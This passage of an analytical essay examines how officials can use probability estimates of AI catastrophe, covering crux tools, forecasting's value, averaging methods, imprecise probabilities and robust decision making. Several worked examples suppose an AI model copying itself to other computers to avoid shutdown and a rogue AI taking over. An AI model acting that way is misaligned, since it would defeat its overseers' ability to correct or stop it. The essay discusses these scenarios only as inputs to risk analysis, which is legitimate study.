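The hostile superintelligence in the last row contributes more than a third of her total, but a one-point change in her figure for several AIs moves the total five times as much as a one-point change in the hostile AI's, because she thinks the several-AI case is far more likely. If she were equally unsure of both figures, she should research the several-AI case first. But if she is confident that the several-AI risk is between 9% and 11%, while the hostile AI's could be anything from 10% to 90%, the first range moves her total by only 1 point and the second by 7. Another tool in the map uses the ranges she enters to show how much her overall uncertainty would shrink if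 she pinned down each number.

The map's crux tool compares two people's estimates by swapping one number at a time. In the team's example, one person puts the risk at 10% if there are several AIs, and the other puts it at 15%. Adopting the other's figure would raise the first person's total risk by 2.2 points or lower the second's by 2.4. The effects differ because the first person thinks there is a 44% chance of several AIs and the second thinks there is a 48% chance. Agreeing on a number can also widen the gap between two people's totals. If the more pessimistic person has the lower risk estimate for one branch, adopting the other's estimate raises the pessimist's total further.

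These tools are quick and free, and they can keep two people from spending an evening on a branch that hardly affects either total. But they work only with the numbers people have already entered. The crux tool can show where two people disagree, but they still have to work out what evidence would change either one's mind.

### Has forecasting earned its funding?

In 2026, a forecaster who had spent about a year at the top of Manifold's rankings urged effective altruist donors to stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it. He could point to results from other causes, such as hens freed from cages and lives saved by malaria charities, but not to any important decision that a forecast had clearly improved. He thought forecasters had started with a tool and then looked for problems to use it on, and that the work was dangerously enjoyable because being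 right when others are wrong feels productive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive replied that its work had informed AI companies' safety policies and advice to American national security officials, but that he couldn't publish most of the details. He compared the institute to a think tank, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. He also conceded that experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, that the institute still struggled to fit its forecasts to what decision-makers needed, and that the results so far fell far short of what he had hoped for.

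Readers pointed out that a forecast can influence a decision without improving it. One thought the superforecasters' low figures for extinction might have made the companies' policies worse. The objection is fair, and citing confidential successes can't answer it, because outsiders can't tell whether a forecast changed a policy or was merely added to one already decided.

The chief executive's best public example is modest. The 2022 tournament's forecasts suggested that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and that progress on them did little to explain why people disagreed about the danger. This showed a large funder which numbers weren't worth collecting and helped prompt it to pay for better benchmarks. The forecasters underestimated AI progress, but that did no harm here because faster progress only strengthened the case for new tests.

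The interviews behind the conditional-trees study were also expensive. McCaslin and colleagues recommend the full process only for very important, well-funded subjects, and suggest writing just one or two questions per interview in future. Language models may make the process cheaper. At a small event in 2023, participants rated cruxes from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative, on average, than those written by other participants. The chief executive expects AI to cut the cost of good forecasts by a factor of more than 100. This would help with branches where expense is the only obstacle to an estimate. Where nobody has evidence, cheap answers could do more harm than expensive ones because there would be so many more of them.

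### Five questions to ask before asking for a probability

An official can avoid much of this effort by checking a branch before she asks anyone for a probability. The checks are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest, and she can stop at the first "no".

1. **Is the question defined?** Two people who disagree about the future should be able to agree afterwards on what happened.
2. **Could the answer cross a decision threshold?** If she would do the same thing at every credible value, she doesn't need a better one.
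3. **Does anyone have relevant evidence?** This could be records, test results or experience of similar events.
4. **Will the question resolve in time?** The answer, or an early sign of it, should arrive while she can still act.
5. **Does the expected gain exceed the cost?** The cost includes any delay and the chance that a bad number will mislead her.

Even professionals can misreport what a forecast measures. The institute asked members of its expert panel what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and their average answer was 23%. It first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then restored the original meaning after criticism from titotal and others, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP*. An expected share can be very different from a probability. If every member is sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", the average answer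 will be 23%, but every member may also be sure that most of the panel won't choose it.

The ransomware branch passes all five checks. In the earlier invented example, ransomware does $20 million of damage a year without AI's help and $101 million with it. Suppose a ministry could halve the damage by paying $30 million a year for secure backups. The programme is worth buying if the chance of the larger figure is above about 49%, and the minister's guess is 40%. She can define the increase in terms of attacks and losses, and insurers and security companies have records that they could compare within months. Victims conceal some attacks, so suppose a survey of these companies has an 80% chance of being right whichever figure is true. The survey would still be worth about $4 million to her for the first year's decision alone, far more than it should cost.

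Another branch is whether outside testers will find, within a year, that a leading AI model can copy itself to other computers and avoid shutdown. Suppose this is the 20% crux from the start of the section, and the minister is about to buy the $2 billion safeguard because the risk of the accident is 5%. If the conditional figures of 15% and 2.5% are right, and a year's delay costs a tenth of the safeguard's benefit, waiting for the testers has an expected gain of $0.95 billion, compared with $0.5 billion from buying now. Consulting a panel for $200,000 could therefore easily be worth the money.

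The panel's figures may be wrong. Testers know something about how close today's models are to copying themselves, but have much less evidence about how much such a finding should raise the risk of an accident. If it shouldn't raise the risk at all, and she still waits to buy until the testers make it, her expected gain falls to $0.05 billion. If the panel is either right or wrong in this way, a panel that persuades her to wait must be right more than half the time to leave her better off. The branch probability is worth asking for if she trusts the panel that much, but the unstable answers to the 2030 questions are a reason to ask the panel twice.

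The probability of Carlsmith's Disempowerment step isn't worth asking for. The definition is rough but usable, and the answer could change the minister's decision about the safeguard, but nobody has relevant evidence. The estimates from Carlsmith's reviewers covered almost the whole probability scale, and another panel would probably add one more number in the same range. The question would also resolve too late for the minister to buy any safeguard.

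The minister can't ignore the branch, because her decision still depends on it. But she can ask the panel a narrower question that people can answer, such as how long AI companies have taken to notice that a system was misbehaving and shut it down. Companies could keep records of this, and a regulator could require them to. If companies typically take weeks, she learns something about the chances of recovering from a larger accident, even though nobody can turn that into a reliable percentage.

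## Would ranges, or no numbers at all, serve better?

An official who can't get a reliable percentage for a branch still has to show that branch on her tree. She could give a range, or describe the scenario without odds.

### What ranges on the branches do to the total

Suppose each step in a six-step chain could be too high or too low by a factor of two. The product is then uncertain by a factor of about 5.5 if the errors are independent, and by 2 to the power 6, or 64, if they all run in the same direction. (On a logarithmic scale, six independent errors together are √6, or about 2.45, times as large as one, and 2 to the power 2.45 is about 5.5.)

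Suppose each step in Carlsmith's 5.1% estimate could be off by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the total ranges from about 0.9% to 28%. If they all run in the same direction, it ranges from 0.08% to 64%, with each step capped at 100%. So an author who puts ranges on the branches without saying how the errors are related leaves readers with little idea of the total.

The limit also makes the uncertainty lopsided. Four of Carlsmith's six steps have probabilities of 65% or more, which could fall by a factor of ten but could not double.

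### An attempt to dissolve the risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) uses this lopsidedness to argue that AI is probably less dangerous than most people worried about it believe. A health economist wrote it for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if artificial general intelligence arrives, and had said that an estimate of 3%, for example, would greatly change its plans.

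The economist asked 42 readers of blogs and forums that often discuss AI risk to put probabilities on six steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming such AI gets built. Their average answers multiplied to 18.7%. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same method in 2018 to explain why we see no sign of aliens.

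About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%, around 5% were 50% or higher, and the headline average was 1.6%. Most were small because later answers in a chain can't make up for a low one. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. But the 5,000 products measure how much 42 people disagreed. We could use them to estimate how likely a low-risk world is only if each of the 42 answers about a step were equally likely to be correct, and nobody has a reason to think so.

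### Which average?

The simple mean of the same 5,000 products was 9.65%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. The headline figure is a kind of geometric mean, which gives much more weight to low values.

| Average | How to find it | Result for 0.1%, 2% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Add the three numbers and divide by three | 10.7% |
| Median | Take the middle number | 2% |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the three numbers and take the cube root | 1.8% |

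The essay's version converts each probability to odds first, which gives 2.0% in this example.

Someone who decides by expected value needs the mean, as one reader of the essay showed with a game. You win if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with each equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. The mean is 25%, which is the share of games you would win if you played many times with a newly chosen second coin each time. The essay's average gives 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, you should expect to gain $5 a game, but if you believed the 9%, you would expect to lose $11 and refuse to play.

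The minister from the earlier examples could make the same mistake. Her $2 billion safeguard is worth buying if the risk of the accident is above 4%. If she used the survey's figures, she would turn it down at 1.6%, but at 9.65% buying it would have an expected net gain of $2.8 billion.

The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when pooling the opinions of several people who have judged the same evidence. It has done well at this in tests on past forecasting questions. The economist thought either average could plausibly be defended, but that readers should look at the whole distribution instead. A distribution can help the minister see what to investigate, but she still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard.

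### Branches that rise and fall together

Uncertainty about the steps doesn't lower the mean by itself. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. If they are independent, the four possible products are 4%, 16%, 16% and 64%, and their mean is 25%, the same as 50% × 50%. If the steps are always both high or both low, the mean rises to 34%. The mean in the essay fell from 18.7% to 9.65% because the 18.7% came from multiplying geometric averages for the steps, while the mean of the simulated products comes from multiplying ordinary averages.

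The simulation also combined different people's answers. In another reader's example, Aida gives 10% for each of six steps and Bjorn gives 99%. Their overall probabilities are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If a computer picks between them at random for each step, the average falls to 2.6%, because all six answers come from Bjorn only once in 64 tries. Mixing their answers makes sense only if Bjorn being right about one step doesn't change the chance that he is right about the next. That seems unlikely for two people who disagree so consistently.

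In response to such questions, the economist multiplied each respondent's own six answers together. Some people had skipped questions, so the comparison is rough.

| How the answers go together | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A random person's answer for each step | 1.6% | 9.65% |
| Each person's own answers | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The 17.3% is close to the 18.7% that the essay was meant to challenge. The 1.6% also depended on a few very low answers. When the economist dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, that figure rose to about 7%.

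The survey was more useful for showing where people disagreed. The 14 respondents who considered themselves at least partly expert gave an average of 75.9% to the step in which a misbehaving AI goes on to disempower humanity, compared with 57.0% for all 42 respondents. The two averages were fairly close on the other steps.

### Declining to weigh the range

A distribution needs more unsupported judgements than a single number does. Suppose a forecaster has no idea how large a risk is, and gives an equal chance to every factor of ten between 1 in 100,000 and certainty. Her median is 0.3%, but her mean is 8.7%, because the top of the range contributes nearly all of the mean. If she caps the range at 10% instead of 100%, the mean falls to 1.1%. The minister would buy the safeguard at 8.7% but not at 1.1%, and the forecaster has no evidence about where to cap the range.

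Some philosophers think she shouldn't spread probability over the range at all. They prefer an imprecise probability, which is a set or range of probabilities used where no single number is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which every member has a precise opinion that the evidence allows. Nobody says which members are more likely to be right, so their opinions can't be averaged into a single number.

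Elga (2010) rejects ranges in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but he gives a good example of why people find them attractive. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any single probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems arbitrary, and a cleverer person with the same evidence would be no better placed to choose one. It seems more honest to give a range like 10% to 80%.

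Many people also choose as if some of their probabilities were imprecise. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet against red than against blue. The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than blue, and the second suggests the opposite. No single set of probabilities fits both choices, but a dislike of unknown odds would explain them.

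A range needs a decision rule to go with it. In *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues contrast three rules, all of which reject an option if some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. If the range shrinks to one number, all three recommend the option with the highest expected value. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) uses a numerical example to show how such rules give different advice. They also give different advice on the minister's decision if all she will say is that the risk lies between 1% and 20%.

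| | Expected cost if the risk is 1% | Expected cost if the risk is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the safeguard | $2.5 billion | $12 billion |
| Don't buy | $1 billion | $20 billion |

*What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* describes a rule called maximality, under which she prefers one option only if it does better under every probability in her range. Buying does better at 20% and worse at 1%, so she may do either. Under a more cautious rule, Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), she compares the worst expected result of each option. These are $12 billion and $20 billion, so she should buy.

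Neither rule helps her much. Maximality gives no recommendation in the cases where the estimate matters. Under gamma-maximin, she should buy whenever the top of her range is above 4%, no matter how much of the evidence points to 0.1%, so her decision still depends on one unsupported number, the top of the range.

### Turning down free money

Elga argues that people with imprecise probabilities can make plainly foolish choices. Suppose a woman who cares only about money puts the chance of rain at 10% to 80%. Someone tells her he will offer her two bets, one right after the other, and she knows she will learn nothing about the weather in between.

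| | If it rains | If it doesn't | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Maximality allows her to refuse A and then refuse B, and so give up a certain $5. Someone with a single probability would always want at least one of A and B, because she would want A if her probability was below 60% and B if it was above 40%.

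Elga then looks for a rule that would stop her from refusing both bets. She could bet as though her probability were 45%, the middle of the range, but then she might as well have a single number. She could narrow her range to between 60% and 80% when she refuses A, but refusing a bet gives her no evidence about the weather. Or she could adopt a rule that anyone who refuses A must take B. Elga objects that after she refuses A, B has the same possible results as if nobody had offered A, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat B differently. He concludes that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities, although he allows that the same evidence might permit more than one of them.

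She can follow the cautious rule and still avoid the trap if she looks ahead. She can see that if she takes A, she will also want B, because the two together guarantee $5, while A alone could have an expected loss of $5. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B and get nothing. So she takes A, and then B. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, and Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, both answer Elga with a rule of this kind, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elga has accepted the correction. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think Elga's assumptions are too strong. They defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets, and point out that the cautious rule gives odd results in other cases.

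In a 2026 forum discussion with the same title as Elga's paper, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, one commenter offers a simpler reply: someone who knows both bets are coming can choose A, B, both or neither, and "both" beats "neither" whatever the weather. An isolated gambler who has refused A must still face B on its own, but a government can commit itself in advance by putting two measures in one law. Suppose one programme gains $15 billion if AI progress stays fast and loses $10 billion if it stalls, and another does the reverse. A minister who rejects each because its value is too uncertain gives up the $5 billion that, had she assessed them together, she would have seen they gain in either case.

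### Learning with a range

Imprecise probabilities can also react strangely to evidence. In an example by the philosopher Roger White, someone writes a claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. You know nothing about the claim, and the coin is painted so that you can't tell which side is heads. Before the toss, your probability of heads is exactly 50%. The coin then lands with the claim showing. It has landed heads if and only if the claim is true, and your probability for the claim ranges from 0% to 100%, so your probability of heads now has the same range. Seeing the denial would have had the same effect.

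Philosophers call this dilation. It weakens Good's theorem that free evidence can't lower an ideal reasoner's expected utility. A cautious person who gives heads a 50% chance would take a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails. After seeing the coin, she would refuse the bet because her worst expected result is now a loss of $10, so she would have preferred not to look.

A range can also be too wide to learn from. Someone whose probability of catastrophe runs from 0% to 100% will still have that range after any ordinary evidence, because such evidence can't move a probability of 0% or 100%. If she starts at 1% to 99% and finds evidence that is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming, her range becomes 9% to 99.9%. To get a useful range she has to start with a narrower one, and her choice of what to rule out is as unsupported as the single number she was trying to avoid.

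### Branches that nobody has drawn

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, thinks that the trouble goes deeper than choosing the ends of a range. His argument is aimed at people who want to do the most good for everyone their actions affect, anywhere and at any time. It has three premises:

- To prefer one action on those grounds, you need a reason to expect that you would still rank it higher if you could add up all its consequences.
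- If your grasp of the consequences is too coarse, you have no such reason, and any precise figure would be arbitrary.
- Your grasp is that coarse, partly because many of the possibilities have never occurred to you.

He concludes that concern for the total good gives nobody a reason to prefer any action over any other.

On a scenario tree, possibilities nobody has thought of belong in a branch called "something else". The experiments with car mechanics showed that people underestimate the probability of such branches. If the missing possibilities were only extra routes to disaster, a forecaster could give the branch a higher probability. But DiGiovanni worries that they could reverse the conclusion about whether a policy is good or bad.

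One of his worked examples is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing damage even if their goals are bad. He supposes that the research makes it 2 percentage points less likely that a rogue AI determines the long-term future and 1 point more likely that benevolent humans do. If the rogue AI's future is worth 0.7 and the benevolent humans' future is worth 2, the research does good overall, but if the humans' future is worth only 0.2, it does harm. He calls the numbers wild guesses and says that nothing we know favours 2 over 0.2 or the reverse. A reader who is confident that benevolent people would run the future better than a rogue AI can dismiss the 0.2 case, but would still have to deal with others, such as one in which the research makes companies complacent and a takeover more likely.

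Some critics say the unknown good and bad effects should cancel out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether the good or the bad effects are larger is different from knowing that they are equal, and that discovering one new effect should change what we expect from the rest. Others say our intuitions about which actions are better need only be slightly better than chance. He thinks these intuitions may track something other than the truth, such as a bias in which possibilities people think of.

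A third objection is that ordinary decisions also have unforeseeable consequences, yet nobody thinks we are clueless about those decisions. He replies that in ordinary decisions we understand how things work and have often succeeded in similar cases. This seems right, but it makes his argument weaker against the minister. She wants to know whether a safeguard will prevent a $100 billion accident in the next ten years, and engineers at least partly understand how such accidents happen. The argument is much stronger against someone who uses a tree to decide what is best for the future of the universe.

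Missing branches are no reason to prefer words to numbers, either. If they undermine an estimate of "5%", they also undermine the claim that there is "a serious risk that we ought to reduce". DiGiovanni says that people who rely on rules of thumb still need a reason to believe the rules lead to better consequences.

### Policies that do acceptably in many futures

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a policy when people can't agree on the odds. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, set it out in a 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. Analysts use a computer model to test possible policies in hundreds or thousands of futures. They look for a policy that does acceptably in most of them, then search for the conditions that make it fail and try to fix it. They consider the odds only at the end, when they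 know which conditions matter.

RAND researchers applied the method to a southern California water agency's long-term plan. The plan failed mainly in futures where the climate became drier, less rain reached the groundwater, and imported supplies shrank. Managers could then consider these three conditions instead of arguing over which climate was most likely.

A small version for the minister needs only three futures. The table uses invented numbers to show each policy's regret, which is how much worse it does, in billions of dollars, than the best policy for that future.

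| Policy | Cost | Share of the risk removed | Regret if the risk is 0.5% | Regret if it is 5% | Regret if it is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0.8 | 10 |
| Incident reporting | 0.2 | 20% | 0.1 | 0 | 6.2 |
| The safeguard | 2 | 50% | 1.75 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Strict licensing | 8 | 90% | 7.55 | 4.3 | 0 |

The safeguard's regret is never more than $2 billion, although it isn't the best policy in any of the three futures. The next step is to find the conditions under which another policy would do better. If the risk is 20% and the safeguard removes less than 29% of it, incident reporting would have been better. So the minister should ask engineers how well the safeguard works, which they can partly test, before she asks anyone for another estimate of P(doom).

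She still has to decide which futures are too unlikely to include, though. If she adds a future in which the risk is 60%, the safeguard's regret there is $18 billion, and strict licensing becomes the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Whether a 60% risk belongs in the table depends on how plausible she thinks it is. The method is still useful because it lets her postpone that judgement and see what depends on it.

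The same difficulty affects Narayanan and Kapoor's advice in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think experts turn vague fears into numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. "Let's just cut the charade of quantification!" they write. They say governments should adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

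This is excellent advice for cheap measures with other benefits. Incident reporting would probably help companies fix ordinary faults, so she could support it without any view on the risk of extinction. But if she applied the same test to every policy, she would reject any that fails on the lowest estimate. The safeguard would fail, because it loses money whenever the risk is below 4%. If she rejects it and the risk is really 20%, she is $8 billion worse off than if she had bought it, or $4.2 billion worse off if she has incident reporting instead. A costly measure is worth having only if the danger is large enough, so she can't accept or reject one without some view of the odds.

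### Scenarios published without odds

Climate scientists had this argument a generation ago. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, based on different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. It called all of them equally sound and gave none a probability.

Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at Stanford, objected in the journal *Nature* the following year. The IPCC was now projecting warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100, and a government would plan very differently for a one-in-ten chance of 5.8°C than for a one-in-a-thousand chance. He argued that if the experts didn't supply odds, users who knew less would supply their own. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on what people choose to do, so nobody can measure their probability as a physicist would. They feared that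 experts' guesses would be mistaken for knowledge and hide the uncertainty.

Schneider's prediction came true almost at once. Also in 2001, the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated the main scenarios as equally likely and calculated a 90% chance that warming would be between 1.7 and 4.9°C. RCP8.5, a later scenario with very high emissions, also had no probability attached, and many researchers called it "business as usual". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters complained in *Nature* that people were presenting this worst case as the most likely outcome.

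Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that the odds depend on choices, but experts can allow for that by giving separate probabilities with and without a policy. Their other worry, that a guess from an official body looks like knowledge, is harder to answer. Still, when the odds were left out, readers treated someone else's guesses as knowledge instead.

In *Five Worlds of AI* (2023), the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak sort possible AI futures with a few questions and give no odds. If AI progress stalls, the result is AI-Fizzle. If it continues but civilisation stays recognisable, the result is either Futurama, where AI mostly does good, or AI-Dystopia. If AI transforms the world completely, the result is either a utopia called Singularia or a catastrophe called Paperclipalypse.

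A reader who treats the five worlds as equally likely gives Paperclipalypse 20%. One who splits the probability evenly at each question gives AI-Fizzle 50% and the other four 12.5% each. Fox and Clemen's experiments on partition dependence suggest that many people would move towards one of these defaults without noticing. The list also can't show that AI-Fizzle now looks much less likely than it did in 2023.

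The five scenario names let two people quickly find out that one fears AI-Dystopia and the other Paperclipalypse, and let an official ask how her plan would do in each world. Authors who don't want to publish percentages could help her further by ranking their scenarios from most to least likely and naming an event that would make them change the order.
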